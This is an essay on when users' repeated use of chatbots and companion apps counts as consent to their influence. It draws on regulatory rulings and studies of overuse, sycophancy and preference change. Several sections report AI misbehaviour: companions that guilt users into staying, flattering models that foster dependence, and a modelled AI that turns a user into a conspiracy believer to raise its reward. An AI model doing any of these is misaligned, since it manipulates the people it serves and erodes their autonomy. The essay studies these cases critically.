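Some companies let people refuse for a fee, a model regulators call "consent or pay." In November 2023, Meta told Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union that they could consent to personalized advertising or pay for a version without ads, starting at €9.99 a month on the web.

One can fairly argue that a user who refuses the advertising that pays for a social network isn't entitled to use it for free. The EU's Court of Justice said in July 2023 that people who refuse must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee."

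In an April 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board concluded that, in most cases, large online platforms can't obtain valid consent if they offer users only a choice between paying and accepting behavioral advertising, which relies on tracking what people do. It told platforms that charge a fee to seriously consider also offering a free option with less intrusive advertising, such as ads based on the page a person is viewing. The Board also warned against fees that make people feel compelled to consent, and said that being excluded from a service important to their social life may be a detriment.

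Under American research guidance, an offer of extra credit may unduly influence psychology students if they can earn it only by joining a professor's study. The professor can largely avoid this by giving them a comparable way to earn the credit. Similarly, a free option with less intrusive advertising can largely avoid undue influence on a user who can't afford the fee.

In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms. The Commission found that Meta had not offered users a less personalized but otherwise equivalent service between March and November 2024. Meta disputed the decision. It had already cut its subscription prices in November 2024 and added a free version with less personalized ads, some of which users couldn't skip for several seconds. In December 2025, the Commission announced that from January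 2026 Meta would let EU users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalized ads and sharing less data for more limited personalization. Britain's regulator has been more permissive, and in 2025 it welcomed Meta's plan to offer British users a subscription from £2.99 a month.

These rulings concern personal data, but their reasoning also helps in judging any fee a company charges for refusing its influence. Suppose a chatbot company earns $4 a month from persuading the average free user. If it charges $4 for a version without persuasion, it loses nothing when someone refuses. If it charges $20, the user pays five times what the company loses. The other $16 may buy something else, such as a better model, but then the company could sell the two separately. The comparison is only approximate, since people willing to pay may also be the ones advertisers value most. Some users also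 cannot afford even $4.

### Advertising in free chatbots

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adults in the United States, on the free version and on a subscription called Go that cost $8 a month. The company said it would label the ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, that the ads would not affect those answers, and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. Users could turn off ad personalization or pay $20 a month for a version without ads. Those on the free version could also turn off the ads if they accepted fewer free messages a day.

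That last choice comes close to the free alternative that the European Data Protection Board recommended, except that people who choose it get fewer messages. Someone who asks two questions a day may lose nothing by refusing the ads, but someone who depends on the free version to write job applications could lose a great deal, so her acceptance is weaker evidence of agreement. Acceptance also covers only what OpenAI described. A user who accepts labeled ads below an answer hasn't agreed to sponsored persuasion within the answer, which is much harder to notice.

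Meta gave users of its assistant, Meta AI, less choice. Since December 16, 2025, it has used their conversations with the assistant to help select the posts and ads it shows them, except, at launch, in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Users could adjust their general ad preferences, but the only way to keep new conversations from being used was to stop talking to the assistant. Meta notified users beforehand, which supports a claim of consent, but it then relied on their continued use as acceptance.

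Companies revise such terms often, so anyone reviewing an acceptance needs the version that applied when the user accepted. Knowing what alternatives the user had also helps. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads. A competitor like this makes refusing easy for someone choosing her first chatbot, but it helps much less if she has two years of conversations stored with another company and can't take them with her.

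## What repeated use shows

After a user has stayed with one chatbot for two years, the company that runs it has a record of several hundred voluntary visits. If asked whether she agreed to the chatbot's influence, the company will probably point to that record.

Suppose Hanna has talked to a companion app for about forty minutes on most evenings for five months. The app's character tries to prolong each conversation, because people who talk longer are more likely to subscribe. When she signed up, the terms mentioned "features that enhance engagement," but she could learn very little from that phrase. The company argues that this no longer matters because, after five months, she knows what the app is like and keeps coming back.

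### The case for counting it

Economists often reason the same way. Under the principle of revealed preference, if someone could have had either of two things and took one, she presumably preferred it. Choices have an advantage over survey answers because choosing one thing means giving up another, as Hanna gives up forty minutes that she could have spent on something else. Some people who say they would like to watch less television are only reporting what they think they ought to want.

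There is also a moral argument that an official who tells Hanna she doesn't really want to talk to her companion is treating her like a child. Competent adults are entitled to make poor use of their evenings, and it would be odd to require a company to question every customer who seems to enjoy its product.

The company's argument is strongest on what Hanna knows. Unlike Marta with her trading coach, Hanna has had five months to find out what the app does to her habits. She has seen how the character reacts when she says good night, and she knows how she feels the next morning. Similarly, a patient who returns for a tenth session of physiotherapy surely understands the treatment better than she did when she signed the consent form.

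Inferring consent from repeated use works well for influence that people can see and easily stop. If a coaching app has sent a runner nagging reminders every morning for five months, and she knows how to silence them but hasn't, the company has fairly good reason to think she doesn't mind. But the inference depends on two assumptions that can be false: that what people do matches what they want, and that wanting a product includes wanting its influence.

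### Liking, approving and permitting

Hanna likes the app if she enjoys talking to it. She approves of its influence if she thinks the way it affects her is good, all things considered. She permits the influence if she gives up her right to object to it.

Liking, approval and permission can easily occur separately. A smoker can like cigarettes but wish he had never started, and a patient can approve of his dentist's reminders while disliking every one of them. Someone who thinks a drug trial is badly designed may still let the investigators draw her blood, which is permission without liking or approval.

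Hanna's 150 evenings are decent evidence that she likes the app, although she might come back out of boredom. They are weaker evidence that she approves of its influence, since she may never have thought about what the app does to her. They show permission only if she knew about the influence and both sides understood that coming back would count as a yes.

The company could create that understanding. On the first of each month, it could tell Hanna that the character will try to prolong their conversations, and give her two equally easy buttons to turn this feature on or off. If she chose the feature month after month, those choices would be good evidence of permission. Her forty minutes of use each evening would add little to that evidence.

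### A model of users who overstay

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping the host will move the bowl away, even as he reaches for another handful. A host who assumes he wants more because he ate so many can make the guest's evening worse while trying to please him.

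Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to online platforms with a mathematical model that divides each user into two decision makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it, while "system 2" looks ahead. The researchers treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Until system 2 has had enough, each item is worth *v* to it on average. For each item viewed, the user gives up *W*, the value of what they could be doing instead. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. The item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

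A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 gets something out of the first 1/(1 − *q*) items, on average. It then wants to leave, but it can't do so until an item fails to hook system 1. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them wastes *W*. The expected length *T* of a visit and its expected net value *S* to the user are

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

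If *S* would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all.

In Hanna's case, each exchange with her companion counts as an item. We assume an exchange is worth 1.5 to her while she still wants to talk, and the alternative is always worth 1. The table compares five versions of the app.

| Version of the app | *q* | *p* | Exchanges per visit | Net value to Hanna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 0.900 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
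| Some pull | 0.900 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.900 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Very strong pull | 0.900 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| No pull, better conversation | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

A company that sees only how long a user's visits last can't tell whether the strong pull or the better conversation is keeping her there. Both produce fourteen exchanges, but the visit is worth 1 to her with the strong pull and 7 with the better conversation. As the company increases the pull, her visits get steadily longer until she suddenly quits, so its dashboard may look best just before then.

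The model partly supports revealed preference. System 2 decides whether to start a visit and correctly foresees what system 1 will do, so every visit that takes place is worth something to the user on average. Within the model, then, Hanna's return on the 151st evening shows that she is better off with the app than without it. But the company needs to show that she is better off with the features that lengthen her visits, and her return doesn't show that. She gains 1 with a strong pull and keeps coming back, but she would also keep coming back if the company removed the pull, and she would then gain 5.

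Kleinberg and colleagues compare only some engagement to potato chips. They compare other content to salad, which a host can safely refill, and note that something that appeals to system 1 may also be more valuable to system 2. Their basic model leaves out habit, because using the platform today doesn't change what the user wants tomorrow. It also assumes that users can predict how their visits will go, an assumption researchers have tested on real people.

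### How much social media people would choose in advance

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly and independently assigned two treatments.

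One treatment offered people a bonus of $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps being studied over three weeks. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that some of each day's use comes from habit formed by earlier use.

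The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it right away. The surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal screen time, but using the feature was optional and unpaid. Even so, 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept using the feature into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which is hard to explain if their use already matched what they wanted.

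From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. The study measured the 16 percent directly, but the 31 percent depends on an economic model's assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. The participants had also chosen to join the study, and offering limits without guiding people through them would probably have had a smaller effect.

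The experiment also tested the company's argument from experience. Participants understood their habits fairly well. They correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended, and people in the control group underestimated their future use by only about 4 percent. But those who knew the bonus was coming barely cut back beforehand, although a lighter habit would have made it easier to earn. They cut back about 12 percent as much as the model predicts for people who fully take habit into account. Similarly, after five months with a companion, Hanna may know exactly how her evenings will go and still find it no easier to say good night.

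People can use something more than they would like and still be much better off with it, so none of this supports dismissing use altogether. Even on the higher estimate, people would freely choose more than two-thirds of the time they spend. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the cost of overuse at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the benefit from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

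Participants also varied widely around these averages. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. About 42 percent did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Two people who each spend two hours a day on an app may therefore differ in whether they want to use it less.

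### Using what one would rather nobody used

Someone with perfect self-control can still use a product she wishes did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The researchers could later make a student a real offer and hold her to her answer. Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram, and about 90 percent placed a positive value on the platform. A company that relied on revealed preference could cite these figures as evidence that users value its product.

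The researchers then asked what students would pay, or need to receive, if all participating students at their university deactivated their accounts together. On average, users were now willing to pay $24 to be rid of TikTok for four weeks and $6 to be rid of Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users placed a negative value on the platform. When asked why they stayed, users who felt this way most often cited fear of missing out.

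Any doubt students had that the joint deactivation would happen doesn't seem to explain the result. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an early draft of the research, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that they promised to go ahead if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Students put the chance of this happening for Instagram at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely placed an even more negative value on the platform.

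The exact share of unhappy users is less certain. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, only 33 percent of TikTok users said yes, compared with the 60 percent who had put a negative value on it. For Instagram, 57 percent said yes, which was more than the share who had put a negative value on it. Some students might welcome a month's break from TikTok without wanting it to disappear. But even by the lowest of these figures, a third of a platform's users would rather it did not exist.

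These students may still have consented. A student may have good reasons to join Instagram while her friends are there, and she can knowingly accept its terms. But her daily visits don't show that she approves of it.

The finding may not apply to companion apps, since Hanna misses little when other people talk to their companions. It could apply to AI products that people use to avoid falling behind others. A job applicant might pay for an AI coach only because every other applicant has one, and might prefer that nobody had one.

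### When users of companion apps say goodbye

Hanna's company can also lengthen her visits by making it awkward to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* contains an audit of such tactics and an experiment on whether they work.

For the audit, the researchers had an AI model pose as a user on six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, the model sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now," and two researchers classified the app's reply. The audit covered 200 replies from each app.

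| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

In some replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it hinted at something interesting to come or suggested that leaving would hurt it. Excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, the average was 37.4 percent. Flourish's result shows that a companion doesn't have to behave this way.

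In the experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly varied its reply. After a polite farewell, on average, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it claimed to exist solely for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

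*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found no sign that people stayed because they expected to enjoy it. When the companion hinted that it had more to say, curiosity helped keep them in the conversation. Anger helped to explain the extra messages in every manipulative condition, apparently because people wrote back to object. In 75.4 percent of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it. For example, one participant responded to the companion pretending to grab their arm by suggesting they talk again after eight in the evening.

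Each of these messages would count as engagement in an activity log, including those in which people were trying to leave. A company that used them as evidence of agreement would mistake many refusals for acceptances.

The effect was small: even the most successful reply kept people for less than two minutes. The participants were also new to the companion and were paid to take part. So we can't infer from the experiment why Hanna has come back for 150 evenings, and she may simply like the conversation. In the last of the experiments, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon an app, so a user's return over several months could even suggest that the tactics don't bother her much. But the company can't count the extra minutes after each goodbye in its favor.

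### Flattery and approval ratings

The company might instead cite users' ratings of its product, which seem closer to approval than minutes of use do. But people may rate an AI highly because it told them what they wanted to hear.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They found that eleven models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

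Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such answers. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's behavior as reasonable for half of them and as unreasonable for the other half. People who talked to the flattering model rated themselves as about 25 percent more in the right than the other group did, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

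*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version that covers two of the experiments, reports that people rated the flattering answers about 9 percent higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13 percent higher. Participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Some may therefore have wanted to return because they mistook the model for a neutral adviser, in which case they misunderstood the influence they would be permitting.

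The comparison was rather lopsided, though. The alternative was a model instructed to tell people they had behaved unacceptably, and few people would want to talk to such a model again. So the experiment doesn't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. It also measured only what people said they would do, without checking whether they came back.

Anthropic's research on real conversations suggests something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, for signs that an exchange might distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgments that aren't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. In some conversations, for example, Claude validated a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it wrote whole personal messages that users seemed to send word for word.

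Severe potential for this kind of disempowerment appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but was considerably more common in those about relationships and lifestyle. Users also gave higher approval ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. This was a correlation, and the researchers measured only the risk of harm, so it doesn't follow that these users were worse off. A user who receives a well-worded message to send to her sister has reason to be pleased, but she rates the conversation before she knows how the message will affect the relationship or whether she will wish she had written it herself.

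The low rate is reassuring for most users of a general assistant, but less so at scale. A service with ten million conversations a day could have 5,000 severe cases a day even at a rate of one in two thousand. The company would find few of these cases by looking for unhappy customers.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In Velez and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income, hidden persuasion didn't change people's use of the AI but made them somewhat less willing to continue.

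Over eight weeks, people whose chatbot quietly argued against their view sent an average of four fewer messages each than the control group. The margin of error ran from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more, so the difference may well be zero. They trusted the platform about as much as the control group did. But they differed in ways that a company could not see from message counts alone. They were more likely to say that the platform felt biased and seemed to be trying to persuade them. On a five-point scale, they were 0.14 points less willing to keep using it and 0.13 points less willing to recommend it.

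The drop in willingness was small, and Velez and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory. The steady use is also easy to explain, because everyone received $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. Without the money, some of the less willing users might have left, and the company would have learned something from their absence. The experiment is therefore best read as an example of how an outside reason to stay can hide a loss of approval. Many users of commercial products have similar reasons to stay, such as a saved history or a long streak.

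The result on political views is just as important. The final effect was close to zero, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. People whose conversations offered more openings for the argument heard it more often but were no more persuaded. This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot can steadily change its users' politics without their noticing, at least when its instruction is as restrained as this one.

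People in the experiment kept returning to the persuasive system but hardly changed their minds. This also counts against the assumption, which critics of AI companies might make, that people return to such a system because it has persuaded them. The experiment tested political arguments, so it can't show whether a companion app's efforts to build a habit are equally ineffective.

### Endorsement on reflection

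If neither use nor ratings settle whether a person approves of how a system influences her, one could ask whether she would approve after considering that influence with relevant information. Such approval is called endorsement on reflection.

For Hanna, the relevant information might be that the character's pleas add twelve minutes to a typical evening, that the company wrote them to sell subscriptions, and that she can switch them off. She might be annoyed, or she might want to keep the pleas because it is nice when somebody minds her leaving, even a character in an app. We can't tell from her forty minutes an evening which response she would have.

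The test resembles the idea of authenticity that Al and colleagues use for payments, but it applies to influence that has already begun. It also avoids treating all persuasion as suspect. Daniel, who asked an AI to pressure him into quitting cigarettes, may hate the pressure every day and still endorse it, so measuring how much he likes the assistant would give the wrong answer about whether he endorses its influence.

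If Hanna would endorse the pleas but nobody has asked her, she hasn't given permission. The company only has a good reason to expect a yes. Once she has the information and says yes, she has given permission from then on, but not for the previous five months.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 applies a similar idea, treating reliance on the model as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives rather than making them feel compelled to return. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about her having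 other sources of support.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts less weight on what the user would endorse and more on particular outcomes. In October 2025, the company added a rule discouraging language or behavior that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In August of that year, it had said that it judges ChatGPT less by how much time people spend on it than by whether they leave having done what they came for.

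If someone like Hanna has thought about it and wants to rely on a chatbot for comfort, Anthropic's test seems to allow more of that reliance than OpenAI's rule does. OpenAI's rule is easier to check, because an auditor can look for possessive or isolating language without knowing what each user would think on reflection.

Both companies reject the idea that more use is better in itself, which is a departure from judging a product by its engagement. But the rules describe how a model should behave, and a model that follows them has to infer what a user would endorse, often from only a few messages. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* took place before Anthropic published its constitution, so they don't show how well the newer rules work. Neither set of rules gives a company permission to influence anyone, so a company that builds a companion on one of these models would still have to ask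 its users for consent.

### How a company could measure it

Hanna's company could find out fairly easily what its users endorse. It needs to avoid asking at the wrong moment, such as right after the character has begged her to stay. The answer should also have consequences, since people may claim virtuous preferences when nothing depends on them. Allcott and colleagues solved both problems by letting people set limits that took effect the next day. A user who sets Tuesday's limit on Monday decides away from the temptation and has to live with the result.

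An even better method would let people try both settings before choosing one. The company could pick 400 regular users at random and tell them about the pleas. Half would get two weeks without the pleas followed by two weeks with them, and the rest would get the reverse order. Each user would then choose a setting for the next three months, with neither selected in advance.

Suppose 240 users choose to have no pleas, 100 choose to keep them and 60 don't answer. All 400 had been coming back regularly, so the company would previously have counted them all as agreeing, but only 100, or 25 percent, have endorsed the pleas. Those 100 have also given the company permission, because they knew what they were choosing. The company should turn the pleas off for the other 300, including those who didn't answer. Most users outside the sample would probably also refuse, so the company should turn the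 pleas off for them too until it has asked them.

The company can also learn how strongly people feel about the pleas. It might offer Hanna a discount to accept them for a month and see how large it has to be, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with students and their accounts. If she turns down $10, she clearly does not regard the pleas as part of the fun, but if she would pay $3 to keep them, critics should not interfere with her choice.

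A measured endorsement can still mislead if the influence itself has produced it.

### Does reflection overrule people's choices?

Many people will suspect that appealing to what users endorse on reflection is an excuse for ignoring what they actually do. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a user's real preferences are those of their forward-looking self. This is reasonable when the choice is whether to keep eating potato chips, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

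Suppose Hanna moved to a new city after a divorce, and her evening conversations with a chatbot comfort her. The next morning she feels ashamed of them, mostly because her sister laughs at people who talk to chatbots. If a researcher asks her at breakfast, she says she would like to stop. It isn't clear that this answer reflects what she really wants better than her behavior the night before. She may be calmer and better informed in the morning, but she is also repeating her sister's opinion. Impulses are sometimes a better guide than reflective judgments, which can be snobbish or timid.

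The objection is most serious when someone else does the reflecting. If a regulator decides that no thoughtful person would want a companion, or a chatbot ends Hanna's conversations at ten because it has inferred that she would approve, then other people's ideas about her life have replaced her own. Bad guesses are likely, because self-control problems varied widely among the people Allcott and colleagues studied. A strict limit might save one user two hours a day but deprive another of something she values and has under control.

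The test is much easier to defend if Hanna answers for herself and the result restricts only the company. Suppose she says she doesn't endorse the pleas. She can still open the app every evening and talk until midnight. The company loses only its claim that her visits showed agreement and, therefore, its right to keep using the pleas. If she misses them, she can turn them back on.

If Hanna turns them back on, knowing what they do and free to refuse, her choice should stand even if the company suspects she would decide differently after a week's thought. Competent people don't have to reflect deeply before their permission counts, and most never do. Reflection matters here because Hanna never gave informed consent, and the company wanted to treat her 150 evenings of use as a substitute for it.

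## When the influence changes the person who agreed

Owen lives alone and usually reads in the evening. Before he installs a companion app, a researcher asks how he would feel about talking to it for three hours every night. On a scale from −10 to 10, where 0 is his evenings as they are now, he answers −2. He installs it anyway, planning to use it for ten minutes a night, and accepts "features that help you build a routine." The app greets him at nine and asks about his day, and its replies get warmer the longer he stays. Six months later he talks to it for three hours a night and rates those evenings at +4.

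If the company now explained the features and asked whether he approved of them, he would sincerely say yes. He would be endorsing them on reflection, but the features helped to produce that endorsement.

### Approval that the influence produced

Successful persuasion changes the opinion that a company will later ask about, so the better it works, the more approval the company can cite. By contrast, a surgeon who removes an appendix without permission doesn't change the patient's opinion of surgery much.

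*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the process with a theory from media research called reinforcing spirals. People choose content that suits their interests, the content changes those interests, and the changed interests guide the next choice. Other experiences can weaken the spiral, so it doesn't always escalate. But a user's next request to an AI may partly reflect the AI's earlier replies. Owen's request for a longer conversation in the fourth month is therefore poor evidence that he wanted one all along.

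Economists and lawyers who study nudges face the same difficulty. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves the people it affects better off "as judged by themselves." Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man who doesn't want children into adopting. He comes to love the child, and when officials reveal what they did, he is glad they did it. The government passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, though it plainly wronged him.

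Sunstein accepts that the test has limits. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates people who already had clear preferences, or who wanted help with self-control, from people whose later preferences result from the nudge. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that the test may give no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy either way. If Owen had joined a choir instead, he might now rate his choir evenings at +4 and be just as glad.

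Not every change of preference is suspect. A man who dreads practicing the piano might rate an hour a day at −2 before his first lesson and +4 six months later, the same numbers as Owen's, and nobody would think his teacher had wronged him. Anyone who proposes an account of whose judgment counts has to explain how the two cases differ or accept that they don't.

### Before, after, or without the influence

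Suppose the company had randomly put some applicants on a waiting list and given others a plain version of the app without the routine-building features. It could then use data from people like Owen in those two groups to estimate how he would feel now if he had never had the app or had used only the plain version.

| Whose judgment | Rating of three hours a night | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
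| Owen before he started | −2 | He rejects the habit |
| Owen after six months | +4 | He approves of it |
| Owen after six months with no app | −1 | He still rejects it, but less firmly |
| Owen after six months with the plain version | +1 | He mildly approves |

The earlier Owen has a strong claim, since he was the only person who could give permission when the influence began, and the app hadn't yet affected his judgment. But he had never had an AI companion and didn't know what having one would be like.

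The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks this kind of ignorance can be unavoidable. Her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019) defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something they could learn only by having it, and that also changes what they care about. Her example is an offer to become a vampire. A human can't know what being a vampire is like, and the vampires who recommend it may like it only because the change altered their desires. Devoted users of Owen's app may likewise recommend it in reviews only because using it changed what they want.

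Paul is less worried about new experiences that people can easily undo, such as trying an unfamiliar food. A free trial may not solve Owen's problem, even if it seems easy to undo, because the trial itself may change what he wants. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up over long periods. Owen chose ten minutes and later five more, so he never faced a single decision like the vampire's offer.

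Owen could still have consented. People join the army and have children without knowing how it will feel, and an account of consent that ruled out such choices would be hard to live by. The company could have told him that people who plan on ten minutes often reach two or three hours within six months, and that most of them come to like it. If he had accepted on those terms, he would have permitted the change even though he couldn't imagine the result.

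The later Owen knows what these evenings are like and has to live with the decision. It would be odd to tell him he is mistaken about whether he enjoys them. But the political theorist Jon Elster gave a reason for caution in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was concerned with preferences that adjust to what is available without the person noticing, which differs from deliberately learning to want what one can have.

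A companion app can also reduce a user's other options. If Owen spends three hours a night on the app, he has little time for friends, and some stop calling. He may then prefer the app partly because he has little else. Elster's account suggests that this preference should fade when his other options return if he has only adapted to losing them, but last if he has learned something about what he enjoys. If his friends start inviting him out again and his rating drops from +4 to −1 after two months, that would suggest the +4 was an adaptation. A rating that stays at +4 is harder to interpret, because a strong habit can also outlast the circumstances that formed it.

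Adapting can be sensible, though, as when a runner who injures a knee comes to love swimming. The main differences between the piano student and Owen are that the student asked for the change, could see how his teacher was bringing it about, and kept his other options.

Nobody can ask Owen what he would have said if he had never been influenced, and a comparison group shows only an average for similar people. His uninfluenced verdict may seem neutral because nothing the company did affected it, but he would also know less about companions than the real Owen does. Most importantly, his verdict depends on what "without the influence" means, since he would say no if he had never had the app but yes if he had used the plain version.

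### Averaging a person's earlier and later values

Instead of choosing one judge, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew combines them. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a collective of selves with different values, each of which makes decisions on behalf of the whole. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, turns this idea into a test. Each self's rating of a possible life counts in proportion to a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If *w* is the weight on the earlier self, the value of Owen's nightly habit is

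−2*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 6*w*.

If Owen would have gone on rating his ordinary evenings at 0 without the habit, it is worth having only if *w* is less than two-thirds. Pettigrew thinks people may give more weight to their present self, especially if they don't recognize themselves in the person they would become. If Owen gives his present self three-quarters of the weight before he starts, the habit scores −0.5. If he does the same six months later, when his present self is the one who likes the app, it scores +2.5. Pettigrew requires a favorable result at both times, so the influence fails. With equal weights, it would score +1 both times and pass.

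Asking people for approval before and after can't replace the averaging, because they may approve both times of a push toward a life they hardly value. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who slightly prefers becoming a parent (128) to staying childless (120). Once a parent, this person values life much less but still prefers parenthood (12) to childlessness (8), so they would approve of a push toward parenthood both times. With three-quarters of the weight on the earlier self, parenthood scores 99. Childlessness scores 120, because the person's values wouldn't change, so the push correctly fails the test. Users could likewise sincerely approve of an app both before and after it made them lonelier, if they now felt loneliest on evenings without it.

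The weights are the weak point, because Pettigrew says that whoever does the nudging must find out what weights the person uses, or have strong evidence of what they would choose, and admits that this knowledge is hard to get. A company can't assume equal weights just because they favor its product. Pettigrew also objects to governments shaping people's ends when those people haven't settled them and wouldn't settle them that way, and suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with great power over someone's life. An app maker whose product takes up three hours of a person's evening has some of that power.

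Even a clear pass wouldn't amount to permission. As with Hanna's companion app, it would only give the company reason to expect a yes.

### Reward functions that an AI can change

Developers train many AI systems to satisfy preferences that the systems can alter, which raises the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically, and later proposals build on that description. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, an AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In the paper's model, the scoring can change too. It depends on *θ*, which stands for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and *θ*, so the same person can score the same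 outcome differently at different times.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. Bob scores this at −100 now, but once he believes, he would score seeing more of them at +100 each time. If the AI maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, its best policy is to convert him, because three steps yield −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. The researchers call a case like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by every standard the person could come to have.

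They compare eight objectives a designer might choose, four of which are easy to apply to Owen. Suppose he talks to the app for three hours a night from the start, and his rating rises steadily from −2 to +4 over 180 nights. Without the app, it would have risen to −1.

| Objective | Whose rating scores each night | Total over 180 nights |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Owen before he started | −360 |
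| Natural shifts reward | Owen as he would have been that night without the app | −270 |
| Real-time reward | Owen as he is that night | +180 |
| Final reward | Owen at the end | +720 |

Final reward favors the company most and is the easiest to abuse, because it considers only the person as they are after the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the common practice of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can encourage flattery. Initial reward has the opposite fault. If a man starts therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses, a chatbot that serves his initial values will encourage those patterns even when he would have come to question them. Natural shifts reward avoids some of these problems, but it rules out helping people improve more than they would have anyway.

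The other objectives are no better. One forbids the AI to change a person's preferences at all, and another accounts for only the present moment. A third relies on the designer to name the correct judge. The last allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. It would protect the earlier Owen but also forbid the piano lessons, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings it allows only inaction.

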